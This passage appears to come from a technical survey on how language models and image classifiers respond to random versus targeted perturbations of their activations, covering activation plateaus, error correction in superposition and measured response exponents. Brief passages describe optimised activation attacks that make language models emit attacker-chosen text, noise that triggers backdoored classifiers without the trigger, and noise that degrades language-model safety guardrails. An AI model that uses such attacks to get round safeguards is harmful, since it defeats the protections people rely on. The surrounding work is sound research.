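| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1,500 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
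| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1,500 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The predictions are accurate to within 10% on average. With so few dimensions to search, a linear boundary would give the wide spread seen for MNIST. None of these measurements uses a single random direction. For that case, Fawzi and colleagues show one example, an image of a cauliflower that VGG-F mislabels as an artichoke when random noise is added. The noise needed to cause the mistake is clearly visible, but it was much harder to see when they searched a random subspace of only ten dimensions.

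Fawzi and colleagues studied perturbations of input pixels. Neither the theorem nor the measurements show how large the gap is for a hidden activation, where a perturbation passes through only part of the network.

### Random and sensitive directions inside a network

For small perturbations of a hidden activation, it is possible to calculate the gap. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, uses the approximation

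KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ

where δ is the perturbation and G is a matrix computed from the unperturbed model. Picozzi tested it on 11 language models, with perturbations at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the layers. Across 99 measurements, the median ratio of actual to predicted KL divergence was 1.000, with a range from 0.948 to 1.224.

The eigenvalues of G give the sensitivity of the output along d perpendicular directions. A perturbation of length R along the most sensitive direction produces a KL divergence of ½R² times the largest eigenvalue. An isotropic perturbation of the same length produces, on average, ½R² times the mean eigenvalue. To have the same average effect as the worst case, random noise must therefore be longer by a factor of

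√(d / s), where s = (sum of the eigenvalues) / (largest eigenvalue)

If the output is sensitive to only one direction, s is 1 and the factor is √d, as for the linear classifier. The factor falls to 1, leaving no gap, when the output is equally sensitive to all d directions and s is therefore d.

Real models fall between these extremes. For the final step from activation to word probabilities, Picozzi found that the eigenvalues fall roughly in inverse proportion to their rank, at least from the 2nd to the 80th. If all 4,096 eigenvalues at an earlier layer followed the same pattern, s would be about 9, and random noise would have to be about 21 times as long as the worst-case perturbation to have the same effect. That is about a third of the factor of 64 that a single sensitive direction would give.

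*Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) compares directions experimentally. It finds the directions to which the next-word prediction is most sensitive, then applies perturbations of equal length within that set and within the remaining space. Many of the remaining directions leave the KL divergence almost unchanged. To count the sensitive directions, it uses the participation ratio,

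r = (sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of their squares)

which equals 10 if ten eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. This number rises gradually with depth but stays far below the width of the model. Since r is never smaller than s, the gap between random and worst-case noise must be at least √(d/r) wherever the quadratic approximation holds. A participation ratio of 100 in 4,096 dimensions would put it at 6.4 or more.

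*Shaped SAEs* (2026) finds a similar concentration at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where the singular values of the average effect on the final layer fall off quickly. *JIVE* (2026) reports that random perturbations in image generators generally don't meaningfully change the final picture, and attributes this to a similarly rapid fall in singular values.

Larger perturbations show the contrast too, although the evidence is less exact. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, which introduced MELBO, reports that random vectors mostly rephrased the ordinary answer, if they changed anything, even when they were as long as learned vectors that produced interesting behaviour. This was an impression from experiments, not a quantitative comparison. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the effect by KL divergence and found that sensitivity varied by up to about 70-fold across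 their directions.

### Large effects without meaning

The worst-case direction for a linear classifier points along its weights. Almost no random vector resembles this direction, but it need not look meaningful to a person. Adversarial perturbations of images typically look like fine-grained noise, and a person could not tell from one alone which label it would produce.

Fawzi and colleagues changed a classifier's answer with a perturbation made of words unrelated to the new label. They searched only combinations of "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", shifted and resized, for one that would change the answer. The resulting image looked the same as the original, but the classifier labelled it a pineapple.

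*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a reason such perturbations look meaningless. In a network with superposed features, an attacker can change one feature indirectly by making small changes to all the features that overlap with it. Those features may have nothing else in common, so the combined change looks like noise. The paper supports this with experiments on toy models and on ResNet18, an image classifier. The ResNet18 experiments tested the causal link in only one direction, because the experimenters could not control how much superposition the network used.

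*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows the mechanism in a toy model that represents seven classes in two dimensions. The class directions must therefore overlap, and a suitable perturbation makes the model assign an input of class 4 to class 3. These overlaps are far larger than those in a language model.

Attacks on hidden activations also work in language models. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) optimises perturbations to make a model produce a continuation the attacker chose. The maximum length of this continuation grows in proportion to the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controls. Across models that differ in size by a factor of about 100, controlling one bit of output took between 16 and 25 bits of control over the input. Because the attacker can choose the text, a successful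 attack is not evidence that the perturbation corresponds to a concept. A later section considers whether the same doubt applies to learned directions with interpretable effects.

### What geometry leaves unexplained

A random direction overlaps slightly with every feature, and small effects on very many features could add up to a large one. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. In its experiments, small changes to thousands of directions at an early layer could alter the next-word probabilities more than completely randomising a few directions closely tied to the prediction, although the effect per direction was still small.

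Random noise does affect at least some of a language model's later computation. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to the activations for one sentence and then asked the model which sentence they had perturbed. All eight models, which had between 8 and 36 billion parameters, could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy.

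If w·u is small, the reading w·a changes slowly as R grows, but still in proportion to R. For small perturbations, the L2 distance at a later layer should also grow roughly in proportion to R, with a gentler slope for a random direction than for one the layers read strongly. KL divergence grows with the square of R, so a perturbation at a tenth of full size has about 1% of the full effect. A KL curve therefore looks flat near zero even when the network has no special tolerance for noise. An L2 curve that stays near zero over a wide range and then rises steeply is much harder to explain, because a small overlap only reduces the slope.

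## Flat responses around real activations in language models

In 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel pushed activations of GPT-2 small in random directions and found that the output barely changed for small perturbations, then changed quickly as the perturbations grew. They call the flat stretch an activation plateau. It appears in the L2 distance and cosine similarity of late activations as well as in KL divergence, so the naturally flat start of a KL curve can't fully explain it.

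### Real and artificial starting points

Heimersheim and Mendel used ten-token passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They changed only the activation at the last position, as it entered the second of the model's 12 layers. They started either from a passage's real activation or from an artificial one, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. From each starting point, they moved the activation in random covariance-matched directions and measured how far the output moved from its initial value.

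Rotating a real activation barely changed the KL divergence until the angle reached about 40 degrees, whereas rotating an artificial one increased it immediately. Adding the perturbation in a straight line showed the same difference. For scale, two real activations at this layer are typically about 50 apart. The 40-degree figure doesn't apply to isotropic directions, which had much less effect than covariance-matched ones.

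The experiment varies the starting point and keeps the kind of direction the same. A random step is nearly perpendicular to a fixed readout direction whether it starts from a real or an artificial activation, so the geometry in the previous section can't explain why the curve is flat only around real activations. Average length can't explain it either, since the two distributions have the same mean and covariance, and therefore the same mean squared length. The result is therefore evidence about the regions where real activations lie, and doesn't show whether learned directions are special.

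The result could mean that real activations lie in unusually stable places, or that artificial ones lie in unusually unstable places. Heimersheim warns that it may show little more than that GPT-2 behaves oddly away from its usual activations. Matching the mean and covariance removes only the crudest differences between real and artificial activations. If real activations form clusters, for instance, many samples from a normal distribution with the same covariance will fall in the gaps between them.

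*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, October 2026) supports the idea of clusters. The researchers tracked how a model's layers transform simple curves drawn through activation space. They found that natural activations lie in distinct basins that attract nearby points, and that this geometry distinguishes them from synthetic activations with a similar distribution. They also found basins along steering directions. When they adjusted the strength of a language-switching vector to move each activation from one basin into another, the model became significantly more likely to produce tokens in the target language than when the strength was fixed.

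### Moving from one real activation to another

A different experiment avoids artificial starting points altogether. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the activations A and B that two prompts produce after the first layer, at the last position. They then replaced A with a mixture of the two and ran the remaining layers. If F(X) is the final-layer activation that results from inserting X, the distance they measured is

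d(α) = |F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))|

They used 50 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1 and divided each curve by d(1) so that it ends at 1. A response proportional to α gives a straight line with a slope of 1.

One of the prompt pairs Janiak and colleagues tested was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in". In Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, the curve was flat near both ends and jumped sharply in between. The most likely next word is "quiet" for the first prompt and "a" for the second, and the difference between those two words' scores changed in much the same way as the curve. The jump was therefore a change in the model's prediction, not just a large change in numbers that don't affect the output. Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions.

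Pairs of similar prompts gave nearly straight curves. In one pair, a cloud of "mist" rises from an old book in one prompt and a cloud of "dust" in the other. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the two activations probably lie in the same region. That is plausible, but the scaled curve alone can't establish it, because dividing by the total change, d(1), makes a tiny change look as large as a complete change of prediction.

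They also suggest that the regions follow differences of meaning, but their prompt pairs show a simpler pattern based on the last token. Pairs whose curves never got steeper than 1.2 consistently shared their last token, and pairs whose steepest slope exceeded 10 had different last tokens. One of the pairs with gentle curves consists of "Israel, which he commanded our fathers, that they" and a prompt that runs from the end of one Bible verse into the start of another, "And they". These fragments have little in common except a biblical style and the final word. After a single layer, the activation at a position probably still reflects mainly the token there, so the regions at this depth may separate tokens more than meanings. However, the mist and dust prompts show that different tokens can behave alike.

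### Many gates and one boundary

A polytope is a region of activations that share one on-off pattern of ReLUs and so pass through the same fixed matrix. Janiak and colleagues infer that a stable region contains many polytopes, based on gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B. A gate is a number that controls how much of another number passes through the MLP, and a change in its sign roughly corresponds to a ReLU switching on or off. Between one prompt and the other, hundreds or thousands of the layer's 4,864 gates changed sign, though the output typically crossed only one boundary between stable regions.

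The evidence for this inference is weaker than it looks. The comparison covers the gates only at α = 0 and α = 1, in a layer whose input probably also makes most of its change in one jump. All the gates that differed could have switched at the boundary, and none inside the flat areas. Counting the changes at each step would show where the gates switch.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) later made such a count in GPT-2 Large in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*. They divided the number of switches at each step by the distance the MLP's input had moved, and found that this ratio rose moderately at the boundary in nearly every layer. The input also moves farthest there, so a large share of the switches must occur at the boundary. How many polytopes fit inside a flat region remains unknown, and Janiak and colleagues call their evidence on its size indirect.

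### Effects of training and size

The comparison with artificial activations lacked a baseline from untrained models. To get one, Janiak and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from a collection of English books and repeated the interpolation at successive stages in the training of OLMo, a family of open models. With random weights, the median curve was close to straight, meaning that the output changed almost in proportion to the activation. The curve grew steadily sharper during training, so the flat areas are a product of training. The sharpening levelled off earlier in the model with 1 billion parameters than in the one with 7 billion.

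The median curve probably sharpens both because more pairs cross a boundary and because each boundary gets narrower. The evidence comes from two-dimensional slices through three real activations, with each point coloured by how closely its output resembled the output at each of the three. Before training, the colours shaded smoothly into one another. As training went on, areas of solid colour appeared and the borders between them narrowed, and in some slices an existing area seemed to split in two.

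Larger models also had sharper boundaries in both OLMo and Qwen2, over a range from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Depth may explain some of this. The larger OLMo model has 32 layers and the smaller one has 16, so a perturbation after the first layer passes through about twice as many. Depth can't explain the difference between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which both have 28 layers, but three sizes of one family are weak evidence for a general scaling law.

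Janiak and colleagues saw similar curves in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, and they don't explain the exception. So training a capable language model doesn't always produce a flat response of this form.

### More layers, flatter plateaus

Shinkle and Heimersheim asked where in the network the flatness arises. They interpolated between two texts that differ only in the last token, rotating the activation from one to the other, and recorded the result at every later layer of GPT-2 Large. Their measure is

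d = |x − A| / (|x − A| + |x − B|)

where x is the recorded activation, and A and B are the activations that the two texts produce at the same layer. It runs from 0 at the first text to 1 at the second.

Each successive layer made the plateaus flatter and the boundary sharper. Moving the interpolation earlier while always recording at the last layer had the same effect. Another test moved both the interpolation and the recording through the network, keeping the number of layers between them fixed. That number was the main factor, though early layers sharpened the curve somewhat more than late ones.

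A hypothetical example shows how a small effect can build up over layers in this way. Suppose each layer moves a point at position t between the two texts, where t runs from 0 to 1, to 3t² − 2t³. Each layer then pulls every point slightly towards the nearer end.

| Position before | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 0.30 | 0.216 | 0.120 | 0.005 |
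| 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.389 | 0.263 |
| 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.611 | 0.737 |

No single layer has a sharp boundary, since the steepest slope is only 1.5. But the slope at the midpoint grows to about 5 after four layers, and would be about 26 after eight. After four layers, points that began at 0.10 and 0.30 have almost merged, while those that began at 0.45 and 0.55 are nearly five times as far apart as they were.

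Measurements in GPT-2 Large are consistent with this. The distance between consecutive recordings peaks at the boundary, and so does each MLP's sensitivity to very small changes in its input, as measured by its Jacobian. The peak looks narrower in deeper layers. Shinkle and Heimersheim expect this because earlier layers have already moved most of the points away from the boundary.

Shinkle and Heimersheim also tested which blocks cause the plateaus. In each layer, they replaced a block's output with its average over the whole interpolation to hold it constant. Doing this to the MLPs removed the plateaus completely, while doing it to the attention blocks made little difference. The experiment probably understates what attention can do, because only the last token differed between the texts, so attention read the same earlier tokens throughout. A version of GPT-2 Large without the Norm step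 gave almost identical curves, so the plateaus don't depend on that step. That version was adapted from the ordinary model, however, and they caution that a model trained from the start without normalisation might work differently.

Janiak and colleagues found a matching result in Qwen2-1.5B. When they interpolated after the 7th layer instead of the 1st, the curves became smoother but kept a clear jump near the middle. The 40-degree figure for GPT-2 small therefore depends on perturbing the second layer and measuring at the output, and a later perturbation would probably leave a shorter plateau. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim account for this when choosing where to measure, and they avoid the final layer of the residual stream because it behaves atypically.

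### When random perturbations do change the output

Random perturbations do change the output when they are large enough, but their effect depends as much on where they enter as on their length. GPT-2 small began to respond at about 40 degrees when the perturbation was applied at the last position, which predicts the next token. By contrast, GPT-2-XL still wrote coherent text with the tenfold random vector that Turner and colleagues tried.

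Turner and colleagues added their random vector elsewhere, at only two positions near the start of the text. They matched its length at each position to that of the Anger–Calm vector, which is zero at the first position because both of its prompts open with the same marker. The noise could affect later positions only through attention, which uses a normalised copy of each activation, so making the vector ten times longer doesn't make its effect there ten times larger. Turner and colleagues also found that changing the last position reliably broke the model's syntax.

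Some vectors without a useful meaning disrupt a model's text even at moderate length. Turner and colleagues made one, about as long as the ordinary Anger–Calm vector, by subtracting the activations for blank space from those for a string of random characters. Only the choice of characters was random, since the model had computed both sets of activations from actual input.

The effect of perturbing more positions depends on whether they all receive the same noise. Suppose a later position attends equally to nine earlier ones. If each of the nine carries independent noise, the average has a third of the length of a single noise vector. If all nine carry the same random vector, the average has its full length. "Random noise at every position" can therefore describe two interventions of very different strength. This calculation covers only a single averaging step, and a trained attention block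 can depart from it considerably, since it may attend to only one position.

Sampling can also hide a change. For their main demonstrations, Turner and colleagues set top-p to 0.3, so the sampler considers only the most likely tokens, taken in order until their probabilities add up to at least 30%. Ignoring their penalty on repeated tokens, a leading token with a probability of 30% or more is always chosen. If a perturbation cuts such a token from 90% to 31% and raises all the others in proportion, the KL divergence is 0.77, well above the 0.5 that Heimersheim and Mendel use to mark the end of a plateau. The sampler still chooses the same token.

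Sampling can also exaggerate the effect of a perturbation. Each sampled word becomes part of the input for every later word, so a very small perturbation that changes one word can make the rest of the completion diverge. Turner and colleagues repeated their demonstrations with other sampling settings and report that all of them held up, but unchanged text is still weak evidence that the output distribution is unchanged.

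### Small and large noise in image classifiers

In *APEX*, Ren, Luo and Li (2026) added increasing amounts of fresh Gaussian noise after every activation function in image classifiers. They ran each image through many times and counted how often the network predicted each class. With small noise, the outcome depended on the image. A typical photograph of a horse kept its label in most runs at a noise level σ of 0.2, while the network soon began to classify an unusual one as a bird or an aeroplane.

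They define the escape noise of an image as the smallest σ at which the network predicts its original class in no more than half the runs. In a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10, the average escape noise fell steadily as the share of training images with random labels grew. This agrees with the smaller layer cushions that Arora and colleagues measured after training on shuffled labels. During training, the network's confidence kept rising while the escape noise hardly changed, so noise tolerance does not simply reflect confidence.

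With large noise, the image stops mattering. For a ReLU network, Ren and colleagues prove that the scores for the classes take the form

scores = σg + e

where g depends on the noise and the weights but not on the image, and e depends on the image but stays below a fixed size however large σ becomes. Dividing every score by σ doesn't change which is highest, so the winner is the class with the largest entry of g + e/σ. If g puts one class ahead by 1, and e can favour another by at most 5, the noise alone decides as soon as σ exceeds 5.

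Their measurements confirm this. As σ grew, the distribution of predicted classes became the same for every image, though it still reflected the network's training. In networks with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes them predict one chosen class, large noise produced that class in most runs even without the trigger. The effect was weaker in vision transformers, where the predictions partly spread out again at higher noise. The proof doesn't cover a normalised residual stream, so a language model may pass from the first regime to the second differently.

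Random noise in the activations can degrade safety guardrails in language models too, according to Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz (2025), whom Ren and colleagues cite.

### Noise that leaves the answer unchanged

Later layers can retain information about a perturbation even when the output stays flat, as noise-recognition experiments by Fornasiere and colleagues show. They perturbed the activations for one of two sentences, at every token and in the output of every attention block and MLP, then asked the model which sentence they had perturbed. Besides Gaussian noise, they tried dropout, which sets randomly chosen entries to zero and scales up the rest to compensate.

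A model could score well here if the noise biased it towards choosing the disturbed sentence, whatever the question. The control experiment kept the noise but used an easy question, such as which sentence was about animals. The disturbed sentence was the right answer half the time, so a model that always chose it would score 50%. All the models scored above 95% until the noise reached a certain level. The table gives that level for four of them, along with the level at which recognition first differed from chance.

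| Model | Noise first affects recognition (σ) | Easy answers fall below 95% (σ) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.05 | 0.105 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.09 | 0.24 |

Between the two levels, the noise doesn't change the model's answers to easy questions but does affect what it can report. The upper level is 66 times the lower for Olmo and two to three times for the Qwen models. For Llama the levels are almost equal, so there is hardly any range of noise in which it answers every easy question correctly and can also find the noise. The values of σ aren't scaled to the size of each model's activations, so comparing them doesn't show which models tolerate more noise.

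Accuracy stopped changing once the disturbed sentence had about 15 tokens, and most models reached up to 90% with only three tokens.

Naming the kind of disturbance was much harder. Without examples, only Qwen3-32B showed any sign of being able to do this, and it was heavily biased towards answering "dropout". It correctly called 4.3% of noisy sentences "noise" at the lower noise level and 15.5% at the upper level. When the options were the near-synonyms "masking" and "jitter", which didn't produce that bias, it correctly labelled 89.6% of noisy sentences. After nine labelled pairs of examples, its average accuracy was a little above 70%.

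These results show that information about a random perturbation can reach the output when a question requires it, even though the answer to another question stays the same. A plateau measured on one prompt therefore doesn't prove that the perturbation has disappeared. The results don't establish an activation plateau in the sense of a flat L2 curve, because the noise was added at every layer and the measure was coarse. A choice between two letters can stay correct even when the probabilities change a lot.

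How the models find the noise is unclear. The noise might make the sentence's own words look improbable, which a model could notice without direct access to its activations. Fornasiere and colleagues tested this by giving the same sentence twice and disturbing only the second copy. The disturbed copy didn't look less probable than the first, which is expected because the model had just read the same words. They leave open whether it looked less probable than a clean second copy would have. If it did, the noise changed the next-token probabilities inside the sentence, so the response there was not flat.

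## Error correction as an explanation of the flat response

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for activation plateaus because a theory predicted them. A network that computes with superposed features over many layers has to remove interference between the features before it builds up. A small random perturbation changes the features in much the same way as interference does, so a mechanism that removes interference should also remove the perturbation.

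### Computing with overlapping features

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) works out the theory for features that are either present or absent, with only a few present on any input. When a later layer reads a feature, the result should be 1 or 0, but the feature directions overlap, so it is off by less than a bound ε.

The model requires ε to be small. This is stricter than requiring a cut-off between "present" and "absent", which would allow the gap between the two cases to be arbitrarily narrow. Hänni and colleagues show that with only a cut-off, the next layer may be unable to compute even whether two features are both present.

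Their main example is a network that computes the AND of every pair of features. For two features with values x₁ and x₂, a single neuron can compute this as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 only when both are present. Using one neuron per pair would take about 5 billion neurons for 100,000 features. Far fewer are enough if each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1 before the ReLU. To read the AND of a particular pair, the network averages the neurons whose subsets contain both features. When the pair is absent, most of these neurons output 0, but a few respond because their subsets contain two other features that are present. Averaging keeps this error small but doesn't eliminate it, so some error passes to the next layer.

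The error can grow exponentially over many layers. An error of 0.05 that tripled at each layer would reach 1.35 after three layers and exceed the signal. Hänni and colleagues therefore put an error-correction layer after every computation layer, which doubles the depth of the network. Adler and Shavit give the first lower bounds for this kind of computation in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), which limit how far any network can compress it.

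### A unit that turns 0.05 into 0

The correction layer is built from units of this form:

round(x) = 3 · [ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)]

The output is 0 for any input up to 1/3, rises in a straight line to 1 at 2/3, and stays there. An input of 0.05 gives 0, and inputs of 0.95 and 1 both give 1.

An error of 0.05 is realistic for a wide network with few active features. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) gives the interference on one reading as about √(k/d) when k features are present in d dimensions. Ten features in 4,096 dimensions give 0.049.

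Suppose the network has 100,000 features and one such unit for each. The largest interference on any unit is about 0.24, so every unit for an absent feature outputs 0. Adding a random vector of length 1 changes each reading by about 0.016. This raises the typical interference only from 0.049 to 0.052, and all these units stay at 0. A push along the direction of an absent feature goes almost entirely into one reading, and that feature's unit starts to respond when the push has a length of about 1/3. A random vector has to be about 3.1 long before even the most affected unit responds. That is nearly as long as the activation, since ten perpendicular vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length √10, or about 3.2.

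The example therefore has a flat stretch in every direction, but a much shorter one along a feature's own direction. Stefan Heimersheim explains the GPT-2 results in the same way, using rough figures of 100 active features out of 20,000. He admits that the evidence for the spreading is messy. When he fed random directions into a sparse autoencoder, they activated anywhere from 10 to 20,000 of its features, most often around 30, and he wasn't sure this was the right way to count features.

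A real layer has too few neurons to give each feature its own unit. The correction layer in the proof has roughly as many rounding units as dimensions, so the features share them. Each feature adds 1 or −1 to a random set of units, each unit rounds its total to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2, and the layer reads off each feature by averaging over its set. With 100,000 features, ten of them present, in 4,096 dimensions, the construction connects each feature to about 20 units and each unit to about 494 features. Errors of 0.05 from 494 features, with random signs, typically add up to 1.1. Rounding can remove only errors below 1/3, so the layer fails at this size. The theorem applies to networks that grow without limit and doesn't show how a model 4,096 dimensions wide could correct errors with so few neurons.

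The width of the activation is less of an obstacle than the number of neurons. Li and colleagues calculate how many dimensions are needed to read every pairwise AND correctly with high probability, if each AND has its own unit:

d ≈ k · (3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))²

where m is the total number of features. For k = 10 and m = 100,000 this gives about 1,260 dimensions. The formula is exact only in the limit of large k, so the figure is rough, but 4,096 dimensions leave a comfortable margin.

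Hänni and colleagues also list ways their model may not fit real networks. Features may be less sparse than the model assumes. Many may also be graded, and a rounding unit would erase a true value of 0.3 along with the noise. In connection with sparse autoencoders, the paper mentions another unit that sets small values to 0 and leaves larger ones unchanged. Hänni and colleagues call the plateaus in GPT-2 small "weak evidence" for error correction, which is fair, because a flat curve along random directions doesn't show that the network treats features differently from anything else.

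### Why a quadratic response cannot single out the features

To compare features with other directions, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use a general formula for the response to a perturbation v:

R(v) = F( Σ wᵢ |fᵢ·v|^p )

Each fᵢ is a feature direction of length 1, wᵢ is the network's sensitivity to that feature, and F converts the sum into the measured response. The exponent p determines how much concentrating a perturbation in one feature increases its effect.

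With 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions again, assume that their directions are spread evenly and all weights equal 1. A random unit vector's squared overlap with each feature averages 1/4,096, so the squares add up to 100,000/4,096, or 24.4. A feature direction has an overlap of 1 with itself and similar small overlaps with all the others, so its squares add up to 25.4. A quadratic response therefore hardly distinguishes the two. A fourth-power response distinguishes them clearly because it makes small overlaps negligible. The average fourth power for a random vector in d dimensions is 3/(d(d + 2)), and 100,000 of these add up to only 0.018, compared with 1.018 for a feature direction.

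| Exponent p | Sum for a random direction | Sum for a feature direction | Length a random vector needs for an equal response, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 1.02 |
| 2.3 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 1.018 | 2.7 |

A quadratic response can't make every feature stand out from mixtures, even if the features have unequal weights. Suppose the response is 4x² + y², where x and y are the amounts of two perpendicular features. A perturbation of length 1 has an effect of 4 along the first feature, 1 along the second, and 2.5 along an even mixture of the two, so the mixture has a larger effect than the second feature. In general, a quadratic response in 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 independent sensitivities. If they are all equal, no direction stands out, and if they differ, some mixtures have a larger effect than some features. Within this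 formula, only an exponent above 2 can make all 100,000 features stand out from mixtures of them.

The outer function F makes no difference to this. If F stays near zero and then rises steeply, every direction has a plateau, even when p is exactly 2. A plateau can therefore occur in a network that doesn't treat features specially.

### Chan's objection and Heimersheim's reply

Lawrence Chan, one of Hänni's co-authors, argued in a comment under the 2024 report that its results provide little evidence about superposition. He thinks two ordinary properties of a good model would be enough to produce them. The model behaves correctly on ordinary text, where correct behaviour seldom depends on small details of the input, and it reads information from its activations along particular directions.

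Chan explains the plateaus with the example of a multiple-choice question that follows five worked examples. Replacing the examples with five others changes the activations somewhat, but the correct answer stays the same. A model that usually answers correctly must therefore give the same answer despite changes of about that size. Training does not require the same stability around artificial activations. The sensitivity to certain directions follows from geometry, since a random perturbation is nearly perpendicular to every direction the model uses. Chan regards the results mainly as a check that the measuring techniques work.

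Heimersheim agreed that his results don't distinguish superposition from its absence, and said he had assumed superposition. But he didn't accept correct behaviour as an explanation, because it doesn't explain how the network suppresses the change. He considered three possibilities. The preferred answer might have such a large lead that it survives a real change in the probabilities, but then he would not expect the KL divergence to stay flat. The final conversion of activations into probabilities might hide the change, but he reported that when he perturbed the 12th layer instead of the 2nd, the difference between the two kinds of direction he was comparing disappeared. The remaining possibility is that the layers in between pass on less of the perturbation when the activation is a normal one. He suggested ReLU thresholds as one simple mechanism for this, and granted that the mechanism need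 not be the one in the superposition theory.

Chan's account explains why training would produce a flat response, and error correction is one way for the layers to achieve it. Chan's second fact can't produce flatness by itself, because a linear reading changes in proportion to the perturbation from the start. A response made only of linear readings also has an exponent of exactly 2, since its squared length is a sum of squares. Measuring the exponent can therefore show whether linear readings are enough.

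### Mixing two directions

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim estimate the exponent by perturbing activations towards mixtures of two directions. Their main experiment uses the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B at layer 2 and measures the L2 distance at layer 40, the second-to-last. For each pair of directions they proceed as follows:

1. They take 30 activations, called anchors, from the last token of five-token passages of web text. At each anchor they remove from both directions any part that lies along the activation, and make the two perpendicular to each other.
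2. They form the mixture cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂. At φ = 0 this is the first direction alone, at 90 degrees it is the second, and at 45 degrees it is an even mixture.
3. They rotate each anchor towards the mixture by an increasing angle α and take the median response over the anchors.
4. They record the plateau-breaking angle, the smallest α at which this median exceeds a threshold. The threshold is half the largest response that *both* directions can reach alone.

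A rotation by α moves the activation sideways by |a| sin α, of which |a| sin α cos φ lies along the first direction and |a| sin α sin φ along the second. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put these two amounts into the formula for R and assume that the mixture barely overlaps with any other feature. The angles for the pure directions, α₁ and α₂, fix the two weights. F and the length of the activation then cancel, which leaves

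(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

This is the equation of a superellipse. If each axis is scaled by its own plateau-breaking angle, p = 2 gives a circle, and a larger p gives a curve that bulges towards the corners of a square. As p goes to infinity, the curve approaches the square, where each direction has an independent threshold, as with the rounding units above.

Suppose each pure direction breaks the plateau at 20 degrees. An even mixture then breaks it at 20 degrees if p = 2, 21.0 if p = 2.3, 22.6 if p = 3, and 28.9 if the thresholds are independent. Because the scaling removes any difference in sensitivity between the two directions, a high exponent indicates that a direction has a larger effect than its mixtures with another direction, not just that its effect is large.

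### The measured exponents

For wealth and gender, the best-fitting exponent is 2.40, and the measured points lie an average of 1.2% from the curve. To test whether this holds generally, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built 33 contrastive directions, with 14 for concepts such as honesty, tense and sentiment, 10 for natural languages and 9 for programming languages. They kept the 318 pairs with a cosine below 0.1 in absolute value, because making two strongly overlapping directions perpendicular would distort them.

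| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean exponent | 95% interval for the mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder, most active | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 |
| Optimised (MELBO) | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Random difference | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 |

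Random differences are the closest control, and the interval for the contrastive directions lies well above theirs. The evidence for the optimised directions is much weaker, since their interval starts at 2.01 and overlaps those of all three baselines. Principal components also have an exponent of about 2, so high variance doesn't account for the result.

An exponent of 2.3 instead of 2 means an even mixture must go only about 5% farther than a pure direction of the same sensitivity. The fits are close enough to detect this difference, with a median error below 2% for every type of direction.

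In another test, 40 pairs of contrastive directions were gradually rotated towards random ones. The exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0, as expected if it depends on how well the directions match something specific in the network.

They then repeated the contrastive measurements with other settings. They perturbed at layers 5, 10 and 20, measured at layers 30 and 35, added vectors instead of rotating, halved and doubled the threshold, and took anchors from English and Chinese Wikipedia and from code. They also tried five other models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. The mean exponent was always between 2.24 and 2.63. It also stayed above 2 when they used KL divergence. The naturally flat start of a KL curve can't explain this, because squaring the response changes only F. These checks cover only contrastive directions, so the evidence that they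 differ from the baselines comes only from Gemma-2-9B.

### A network with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried the method on a small artificial network in which the features are known. Dmitry Vaintrob, another of Hänni's co-authors, described this network in January 2026 in *A tale of three theories*. Its input has one entry per feature. Two entries are 1, the rest are 0, and all of them carry Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.17. The network has to recover the clean input using 1,024 neurons for 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features:

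output = c_out · Eᵀ tanh³(c_in · E · input)

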